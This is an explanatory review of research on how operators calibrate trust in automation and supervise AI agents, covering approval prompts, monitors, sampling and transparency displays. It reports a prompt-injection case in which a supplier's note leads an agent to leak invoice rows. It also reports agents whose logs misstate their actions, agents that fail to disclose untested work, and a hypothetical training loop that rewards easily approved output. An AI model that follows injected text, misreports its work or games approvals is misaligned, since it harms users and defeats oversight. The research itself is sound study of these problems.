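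With the medium robot, people hardly improved. Freedy and colleagues think its behaviour was less distinct, which made it harder to adjust to. But this explanation fits badly with how well operators predicted events during the missions. When asked what would happen next, such as whether the robot would kill more enemies in the coming minute, they were right about 85% of the time with the medium and high robots, but only about 60% of the time with the poor one. By this measure, the medium robot was more predictable than the poor one. People may have improved less with it because they had less room to improve.

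The order in which people used the robots also mattered. Those who started with the poor robot went on to drive the better ones further by hand than those who started with the most competent one. Freedy and colleagues advise training operators on a robot similar to the one they will use. The advice is reasonable, but it is based on very few people. There were six possible orders, so if the groups were equal in size, two people followed each order and only four began with the poor robot. Those four may also have kept driving by hand because they had become good at it, whatever they thought of the later robots.

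The printed statistics are also inconsistent. For the fall in workload, the paper reports an F value (the size of an effect relative to the scatter in the data) of 4.90 with 1 and 8 degrees of freedom, and a probability below 0.1%. With those degrees of freedom, a value that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The degrees of freedom are probably a misprint, because the design as described should have 8 and 48, which would fit the stated probability.

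In a less formal trial with one operator, Freedy and colleagues tried to measure trust from behaviour instead of ratings. They compared how often the operator overrode the robot to the expected loss if the robot were left alone. They counted few overrides when the expected loss was high as overtrust, and many overrides when it was low as undertrust. If the robot's true failure rate is known, a trainer could use this comparison to tell operators whether they trust the robot too much or too little.

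### Machines that get better or worse

A machine's competence can change while an operator is still learning it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) built on an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which people judged whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from a machine. For 53 people, the advice started at 50% correct, no better than chance, and improved by ten percentage points after every 50 judgements until it was perfect. For another 45, it started perfect and declined to 50%. Trust fell in both groups, although nobody told participants whether their answers were right.

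A further 49 people began with advice that was 70% correct, and their trust did rise as the advice improved. But during the first 50 judgements, they trusted it less than the people given 50% correct advice had. The 70% group was recruited for a later experiment, not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may be due to the people in each group. These results therefore do not establish that a machine should be fairly reliable before anyone starts using it, to prevent early distrust from outlasting the faults that caused it.

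Holland and colleagues then had 80 people answer before seeing the machine's advice and decide whether to change their answer. Trust didn't change significantly in either group. Yet people's willingness to switch to the machine's answer tended to rise as the machine improved and fall as it got worse. These two trends differed significantly from each other, though neither was significant alone.

People could follow good advice more often without noticing the change, just by acting on their own doubts. A perfect adviser disagrees with them only when they are wrong, and they may already have doubted many of those answers. A poor adviser also disagrees when they are right and perhaps more sure of themselves.

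In a later experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people got immediate feedback on their performance, but their trust still didn't follow changes in the machine's reliability. It depended on how reliable the machine had been at the start. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human AI interactions* also found that some early experiences anchor people's behaviour and lead them to rely temporarily too much or too little on an AI system. People grew more tolerant of the system's errors as they became familiar with it. This tolerance is helpful if they have learned which errors are harmless, but they may merely have got used to errors, which is dangerous.

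Asking people to rate their trust repeatedly may change how much they rely on a machine. Rittenberg's participants rated their trust 31 times. In *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance*, 118 people identified drones in images with the help of automated aids, and those who had to keep rating their trust relied on the aids more. Real operators seldom rate their trust as they work, so experiments that ask for repeated ratings may overstate how much people rely on a machine.

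### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

An operator who takes over from a machine has to do the task by hand, so the decision to take over also depends on how skilled they think they are. Lee and Moray proposed that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the job. John Lee examined this relationship in four experiments for his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*.

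Suppose the supply robot takes a wrong turn on 5% of trips, and its operator knows this. When steering by hand, the operator takes a wrong turn on 8% of trips but believes the figure is 2%. This operator will take the controls and make more mistakes than the robot would have. Telling them the robot's record again won't help, because they need to learn their own error rate.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people in a simulated warehouse used automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower, as expected. Making the work harder didn't change how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In a second task, detecting hostile ships, automation use differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In a third experiment, automation use depended partly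 on how heavy the workload felt. An operator may therefore hand a task to a machine because they are busy, without having learned anything new about the machine.

Jieun Lee also repeated the milk-plant experiment with engineering students. They used the automatic pump 26% of the time when their self-confidence was higher than their trust and 36% of the time when it was lower, a fairly small difference. Some students who had relied on the automatic pump in training then tried manual control and failed several times in a row. They went back to the automatic pump but rated their trust in it very low, although their own poor control had caused the failures. Operators can evidently lose trust in a machine because of their own mistakes.

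Self-confidence may also help people learn how competent a machine is. In Rittenberg's experiments, trust followed the machine's reliability more closely among people who were more confident in their own judgement, perhaps because they felt better able to tell when the advice was wrong. Operators who can't do the task themselves may see hundreds of results without knowing which ones were failures.

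The decision to take over also determines what evidence the operator gets next. Someone who always steers by hand learns nothing more about the robot's steering, so a mistaken distrust of it can last indefinitely. Someone who trusts the robot too much will see it fail if they are watching. An operator who checks only the hard decisions might see an error rate of 20% when the true average is 5%, and may think the robot worse than it is unless they remember that they checked only hard cases.

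### What a run without failures proves

Even an attentive operator with good judgement can't learn much about rare failures. If a machine fails on a share p of its runs, independently, the chance that it completes n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

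(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a robot's failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The robot may be far more reliable than that, but a robot that fails in 1% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing the same record.

To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, an operator would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At ten runs a day for 250 days a year, that would take 12 years. A hundred operators who pooled their records could do it in about six weeks, if their robots and conditions were alike. A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

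Chance will also lead operators of identical machines to different conclusions. If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, about three in four operators will see no failure in their first 300. Most of the others will see exactly one, which suggests a failure rate of one in 300, more than three times the true rate. The first group may think the robot never fails and the second that it needs watching, even though both report their experience accurately.

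The rule also assumes that the next run will be like the earlier ones. If only 10 of the 300 flawless runs crossed mud, only those 10 are direct evidence about mud. The approximation is rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate in mud. An operator who relies on the full record as the rainy season begins is counting 290 runs that provide little evidence about how the machine will handle mud.

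Software updates cause the same trouble even when the weather stays the same. If an update replaces the robot's route planner, the old record is still useful evidence about its wheels and battery but much weaker evidence about its choice of route. Twenty flawless runs after the update leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. The operator can lower this bound using what they know about the update, since a small correction to a working planner probably hasn't made it fail one time in seven. But unless they know that the update happened and what it changed, they may keep watching for mud, which the new planner avoids, and pay no attention to the narrow bridges where it now goes wrong.

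### Why reliable machines get less attention

As a machine continues to work reliably, its operator tends to check it less. Some reduction is right, because the best rate of checking falls as failures become rarer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people become worse at catching failures as a result, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one.

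For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the automation caught stayed constant, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently. The problem seems to arise when people have other work to attend to and nothing new in the machine's behavior gives them a reason to check it.

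This experiment compared constant with changing reliability, and some of the constant machines were consistently unreliable. It is therefore better evidence about the effect of an unchanging machine than of a good one, though people often cite it as proof that high reliability makes operators complacent. The improvement over time found with the sampling model also complicates that account.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. We would expect this from the 3/n rule. If a machine fails once in 10,000 runs, an operator who practices for a year will find nothing wrong in almost every check, which is poor training for noticing a failure.

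A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times and pushed it towards the right hole when necessary. Left alone, the arm would have succeeded 25% of the time for half the participants and 75% of the time for the rest. People failed to correct 11% of the poor robot's mistakes but only 3% of the better robot's, although Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse. They also needlessly corrected 10% of the better robot's correct movements, compared with 2% of the poor robot's.

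Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness could also explain the result, because the poor robot needed 48 corrections by hand and the better one only 16. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second, which counts against tiredness. The result doesn't directly contradict the flight simulation, because in this experiment people had no task other than watching the robot, and even the better robot failed too often for them to forget that it could fail.

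Wang and colleagues propose that designers consider having a robot make occasional deliberate mistakes when little is at stake, so that people make fewer needless corrections. But operators would then learn to expect a higher failure rate than the robot really has, and might start watching for trouble in situations where it fails only on purpose.

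## Supervising a machine whose competence one cannot judge

An operator may have to supervise a machine that has no useful performance record yet, or whose record no longer applies after an update. Without a usable estimate of the machine's competence, the operator can approve each step, do the work by hand, check a sample of the results, compare results with independent evidence, allow only reversible actions, or accept everything. Much of the recent evidence on these methods concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages.

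### Approving each step

Many agents ask the user for permission before taking an action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of its plans for how to do a task. Most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would allow nearly all of them, so the 97% figure doesn't prove that users approve without reading. A better test of whether they read the requests is to plant a harmful one and see who refuses it.

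A research vendor working for Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or refuse requests, one of which contained a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If human approval has a 13.6% chance of catching an error, it prevents on average about a seventh of the loss that a perfect check would.

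People may do better with their own files than these testers did in a practice environment. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers, so tiredness may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic classifier that replaces most requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 that it let through. An operator who switches to such a classifier no longer has to judge each command but has to know how competent the classifier is.

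An agent's requests for approval also tend to leave out the facts a person needs to judge them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

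Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
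| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

More information helped reviewers but slowed them down. At these speeds, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 64 minutes with the full log. Reviewers in the study had only 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Someone who faces hundreds of requests, nearly all of them safe, would probably miss more of the unsafe ones.

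People without a software background can refuse some unwanted actions if the request describes them plainly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 34 participants without this background approve or deny every action in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Only 7 participants let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would welcome that call, so not every approval was a mistake.

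Another 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules settled fewer decisions in advance than they could have. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Overall, about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% among people who had to review every step. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

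An approver who can't tell a good action from a bad one delays the work without making it safer. Suppose the supply robot asks its operator to confirm a destination the operator has never seen. If the operator always agrees, the robot arrives later and makes just as many mistakes. If the operator refuses one request in ten at random, a tenth of the wrong deliveries are stopped, but so are a tenth of the right ones. Either way, the record lists a human approval for each delivery that went ahead, and someone who reads it later may think a person checked the address.

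A long run of approvals can also mislead the software. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learns from a tired user's clicks would stop requesting approval for actions the user had been approving without reading.

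### Accepting everything, or watching

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so the agent acts without asking for approval. Accepting everything takes no attention, but the operator notices only the errors that come to light by themselves. The approach is sensible when a mistake would do little harm, for example when the agent works on a spare copy of the files.

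*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. Another 31, some of which are also among the 80, involved requests that gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Accident reports can't establish how often accepting everything ends badly, because users don't report sessions that go well.

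Experienced users approve more of an agent's actions in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users learn to watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving each action.

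That explanation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of careful watching. People who approve each step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Users also interrupt for many reasons. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. The figures also don't measure how many bad turns these users let pass.

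To supervise an agent by watching it, an operator must understand what it is doing. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent work, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of the agent's reasoning and actions illegible. One participant without a technical background could not evaluate the work at all and said, "I basically trust it," so that person could watch a whole run and still accept everything the agent did.

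### Manual work, samples and reversible actions

An operator who does the task by hand avoids the machine's errors but makes their own, and loses the time the machine would have saved. Some soldiers have still preferred manual control, but it works only for people who have the skill and take over in time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that a user must find and define a problem before taking control to fix it.

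People who lack the relevant skill may give up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, users who seemed to be novices at the task gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A language model judged each user's expertise from the session, partly by whether the user corrected the agent, so users may have looked more expert when their sessions went well.

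Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything but catches few errors. Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries, 5 of them to the wrong place, and the operator checks 10 at random. The sample has a 42% chance of containing at least one error, and it contains 0.5 errors on average. Like the early checks on a new robot, a sample is more useful for estimating the error rate than for catching individual errors.

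An estimate of a machine's error rate depends on who checks its work. If a reviewer recognises only four errors in ten, a machine that errs on 10% of tasks will seem to err on 4%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that employers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Employers can also use the results to correct the estimate. If a reviewer finds 4 of 10 planted errors and 8 real ones, there are probably about 20 real errors, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

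Restricting a machine to reversible actions limits the harm its errors do, though it does not catch them. An operator might keep an untested robot on tracks where a truck can reach it, which would leave some villages without deliveries. Software agents may lose less under such a restriction. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic's autonomy study classed only 0.8% as apparently irreversible. A user asked to approve only those would see one request for every 125 actions and might have the patience to read it.

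A person or program then has to sort the actions correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts them by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do, and warns that a classifier's mistakes can let dangerous actions through. Yan built a classifier that labels an agent's tools by their consequences, then simulated a user who banned each kind of action in turn. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the bans should have covered.

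Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. In the invoice example, copying the rows into a new file is easy to undo, but the next step, sending the file, is hard to undo, and by then the request looks harmless. Even a reversible mistake can be undone only while a backup exists, so somebody still has to notice it in time.

### Testing the results

Testing a machine's results against independent evidence should be the most dependable method for an operator who knows nothing about its competence. It takes time and catches only the errors that the tests can expose. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this testing.

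Thirty-six people, most with intermediate skill in Python, each had an agent write six short pieces of code. Two were correct, two failed the supplied checks because of an obvious defect, and two passed them despite a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in the result and how thoroughly they had checked it.

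Across the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results, participants found and fixed the defect in 28, or 39%. The rate varied widely from task to task, but participants' confidence hardly changed.

| Task | Hidden defect | Found and fixed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Build attendance lists | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
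| Report the status of equipment | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first-listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The individual rates are rough because each task had about 12 people. But participants were slightly more confident about class times, where one person found the defect, than about tags, where half did. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5.

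In 65 of the 71 tasks, these people did something beyond running the required checks. But in 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. On the billing task, for example, testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

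In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those they didn't realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They found and fixed the defect in the other 26, and in two more tasks by other means. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never had such evidence.

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. A manager who counted tests or asked for confidence ratings would have learned little about effective oversight.

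Some other measures were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when people caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. People who caught defects also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

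After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. Their success with hidden defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't make extra checks more often, but more of those checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Practice may have helped, as may learning that the agent could fail without warning. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

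An obvious failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people saw the tasks in the second order, so this result could easily be due to chance. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort.

### Whether better evidence can restore an independent view

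Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents makes poor supervision likely. An agent produces its plan, reasoning and summary faster than anyone can read them, and these may not match what it did. Users then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and long use weakens the skills they would need to supervise better. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, that version may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

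Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed a small example of the first problem. A web agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. The user believed the log, though a glance at the cart would have revealed the error.

*Looks Fine to Me*, however, suggests that an independent view is not enough. Its participants could read the code and run any test they liked, yet they missed most of the hidden defects. The later steps of the argument also have less support, since much of the evidence on fading skills concerns other kinds of automation or AI writing tools, and Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

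One reply is that designers can base supervision on evidence instead of the agent's account. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that groups pieces of code, or logged actions and their results, into behaviours and links each behaviour to its source. Fixed rules build this map, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own summary. A second AI system, the monitor, uses the map to point out decisions that the user should verify.

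Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors. In one test, they altered 100 programs so that each no longer behaved as documented in five places but still passed its existing tests. With the map, all eight models' scores for locating the altered code rose, by 0.05 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores for explaining what had changed rose by 0.045 at most, and one model's did not rise at all. In another test, on 100 real coding sessions, the best monitors found at least one correct piece of evidence about 61% of the time.

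They also added the method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex for five research tasks. In one task, Codex had tested a connection to an online service using only a saved response. With the method, it told the user that it had not tested the live connection. Without the method, it disclosed none of the five tasks' problems. Five chosen cases can't establish how often the method works. Codex was also reviewing its own work, so the user had better evidence but still lacked an independent assessment. None of these tests measured whether people supervise better with the method.

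The studies of people are less encouraging. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, one group of reviewers saw the full log and another had the combined effect spelled out, but both had the same facts. The second group approved fewer unsafe requests, though after statistical adjustment the difference could plausibly lie between 19.7 percentage points fewer and 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The experiment also assumed that the statements of the combined effect were correct, but in real use an automatic monitor would have to produce them. Tested separately, the monitor detected 89.2% of violations, and reviewers would get no warning about the rest.

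Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned an agent's log to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Pu and colleagues gave 16 people a side panel that listed the agent's decisions as it worked. The participants felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but their mental workload rose. So far, giving people missing facts has a clearer benefit than rearranging facts they already have.

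### Where to look and what to recognise

An operator can fail because they don't know where a machine goes wrong, or because they can't recognise an error. Competence information helps with the first problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, it might have prevented many of the 34 failures in which people never produced evidence that would have revealed the error. A programmer who knew that the agent mishandled boundaries would have tested one class ending at noon and another starting at noon. A general success rate would not have suggested that test. Even a warning about where to look would not have enabled someone to interpret the result.

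That ability seems to come from knowing the work. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Supervisors don't necessarily need to know how to program. In Anthropic's study of expertise, novices at a task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. But among sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups all had success rates within seven percentage points of software workers' rate. An accountant who can't read the billing code may still notice that a refund hasn't reduced a customer's balance.

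## Telling operators how reliable the machine is

Operators learn a machine's limits slowly, and many cannot judge its work by looking at it. A designer or trainer can instead tell them how well it performs. This competence information can be a single success rate, separate rates for different conditions, the reasons behind the machine's advice, or a confidence level for each piece of advice.

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, studied operators who were told nothing about how reliable their software was. Twenty-eight people used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies, while the software suggested flight paths. The suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes, and a poor one could send a drone through damaging smoke. Only 15 people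 noticed that the quality varied. Participants read 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, rejected 11% unread and accepted only 3% unread.

Checking the suggestions helped somewhat, because people accepted good ones much more often than poor ones. But when a mission began with poor suggestions, they rejected more of the good ones throughout that mission. A notice each time the suggestions switched between good and poor might have corrected that first impression and saved some reading. Hartzler and colleagues think people checked so much because they were not very busy. People also had another reason to read first, because if they accepted a set unread, the software picked one of its suggestions at random.

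### One figure for the whole machine

A soldier deciding whether to shoot may have a device that helps tell friends from enemies. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) describes two systems that send a microwave or laser signal to a potential target. If the signal comes back, the target is a friend. If nothing comes back, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment has failed.

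Suppose the device gets no reply from one friend in five. In a sector with 50 friends and 50 enemies, 60 targets stay silent, and 50 of those (83%) are enemies. In a sector with 50 friends and 10 enemies, 20 targets stay silent, and only half of them are enemies. To judge how dangerous a silent target is, a soldier needs to know what share of silent targets are enemies. Knowing that the device recognises 80% of friends is not enough, because the share also depends on how many friends and enemies are in the sector.

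In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether telling people a device's reliability changes how they use it. Twenty-four people identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid whose reliability varied between sessions. Half were told the level each time, and they matched their readiness to shoot to the aid more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability for themselves. This is an improvement, but it does not make friends easier to recognise, so a soldier who becomes more cautious about silent targets will shoot fewer friends but also let more enemies go.

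The same laboratory then put the reliability figure on the display. In a 2011 study, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that people relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability than when the display showed the two separately. According to Gardony and colleagues, people also understand a risk better as "1 out of 10" than as a percentage, especially if they are not comfortable with numbers.

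### One bad drone among four

An operator supervising several machines may need a reliability figure for each. Shaw tested this in an experiment separate from the air defence game. Each of the 161 students supervised four drones, which flew to their targets without help. Software labelled the vehicle at each target as enemy or friendly. Participants could accept the label at once or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds.

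In half of the experiment's conditions, all four drones' labels were always right. In the other half, the first drone's labels were right only 70% of the time, and the other three drones made no mistakes. Some participants learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response, while the rest got neither.

Shaw asked whether people judge each drone by its own record or form one opinion of the whole group, which researchers call system-wide trust. Earlier studies had found that one unreliable aid could lower people's trust in similar aids that worked perfectly. Likewise, uninformed participants with one bad drone trusted and checked all four about equally. Informed participants matched their trust to each drone's accuracy, but they identified targets only slightly better than the uninformed group, with much the same pattern of results across the four drones. Shaw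 concludes that even perfect knowledge of a system's performance may not be enough to prevent system-wide trust.

The uninformed participants' behaviour was defensible. The four drones did the same job, and without feedback the only evidence against any of them came from brief looks at photographs. If four drones run the same software, a fault in one is also some evidence about the others. In Muir and Moray's milk plant, distrust of one function of a pump spread to the pump's other functions but not to independent equipment. Shaw suggests repeating the experiment with four different kinds of drone, which would show whether people distinguish between machines more readily when they have reason to.

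The small gain in performance is also less surprising given how little room there was for improvement. If the drones handled equal numbers of targets, someone who accepted every label would be right 92.5% of the time, so even perfect use of the accuracy rates could add only 7.5 percentage points. To gain any of those points, participants had to recognise the vehicle in the photograph. Someone who could do so 80% of the time would raise accuracy on the first drone's targets from 70% to 80%, and overall accuracy by 2.5 points.

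Knowing the accuracy rates could help participants more by saving effort than by improving accuracy. Someone who knew them could skip the photographs from three of the four drones without losing any accuracy, but a score for correct identifications would not measure the effort saved. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the accuracy rates from that of the feedback, because the same people received both.

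### Reliability in different conditions

Operators who know how reliable a machine is in each condition know when to pay attention. In a 2004 experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson told people doing several tasks in a flight simulation how the reliability of an automatic monitor depended on the context. These people caught more of the monitor's failures than people without the information, and did no worse at their other tasks. Knowing when failures were likely gave them a reason to check the monitor. People who used automation with constant reliability in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's similar simulation lacked that reason.

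Such knowledge also takes little effort to use, because the supply robot's operator can learn once that mud causes trouble and apply that rule on every trip.

Telling operators how reliable the machine will be in each period can also lead them to misjudge individual pieces of advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which people learned, before each block of decisions, how reliable the machine's advice would be. People rejected more correct advice when they expected low reliability and accepted more wrong advice when they expected high reliability.

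If a reliability figure changes how willing operators are to accept a machine's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad, they will accept more of both or less of both. When 95% of the advice is right, an operator who becomes more accepting will gain more from the good advice than they lose from the bad, unless the bad advice does much greater harm. But they will also be less likely to catch each error.

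### Reasons behind the advice

A display can help people tell good advice from bad by showing how the machine reached it. Researchers call this transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues tested it with 131 students, each of whom handled 200 missions. For each mission, the student chose between two uncrewed vehicles by comparing how long they would take, how much fuel they would use and how easily others could detect them. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time.

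In half of the missions, students saw only the weight the program gave each factor. In the other half, they also saw its score for each vehicle and the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain. A careful student could then catch an error by noticing, for example, that the program had left out the rain.

| | Basic display | Display with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
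| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

With the reasons on screen, students made about four more correct decisions in every 100, worked faster and found the work slightly easier. This is good evidence that information about a machine's competence can make supervision easier. But nearly all of the improvement came from accepting good advice. Students caught wrong advice no more often than they did without the reasons, although the evidence against it was on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which a fuller display made people reject less of the wrong advice. Displayed reasons seem to reassure people more than they help them find faults, so a designer who mainly wants operators to catch dangerous errors should not expect much from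 displaying reasons.

The US Army Research Laboratory tried a similar approach with a ground robot that travels with a squad of soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups of 15, who watched a simulated robot and answered questions about it. The first group saw coloured icons for the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second also saw zones on the map where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might hinder the robot, or where conditions would help it. The third saw all of this, along with how certain the information was and the robot's predicted state at the end of its route.

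On one trust questionnaire, ratings rose from 57 to 61 out of 77 in the second group and fell slightly in the other two. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no two groups differed significantly, and a second questionnaire showed no such pattern. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. When the researchers asked which parts of the display were useful, 11 people in the second group named the zones. In the third group, 12 of the 15 people named the simple status icons, and nobody named the certainty markings or the predictions.

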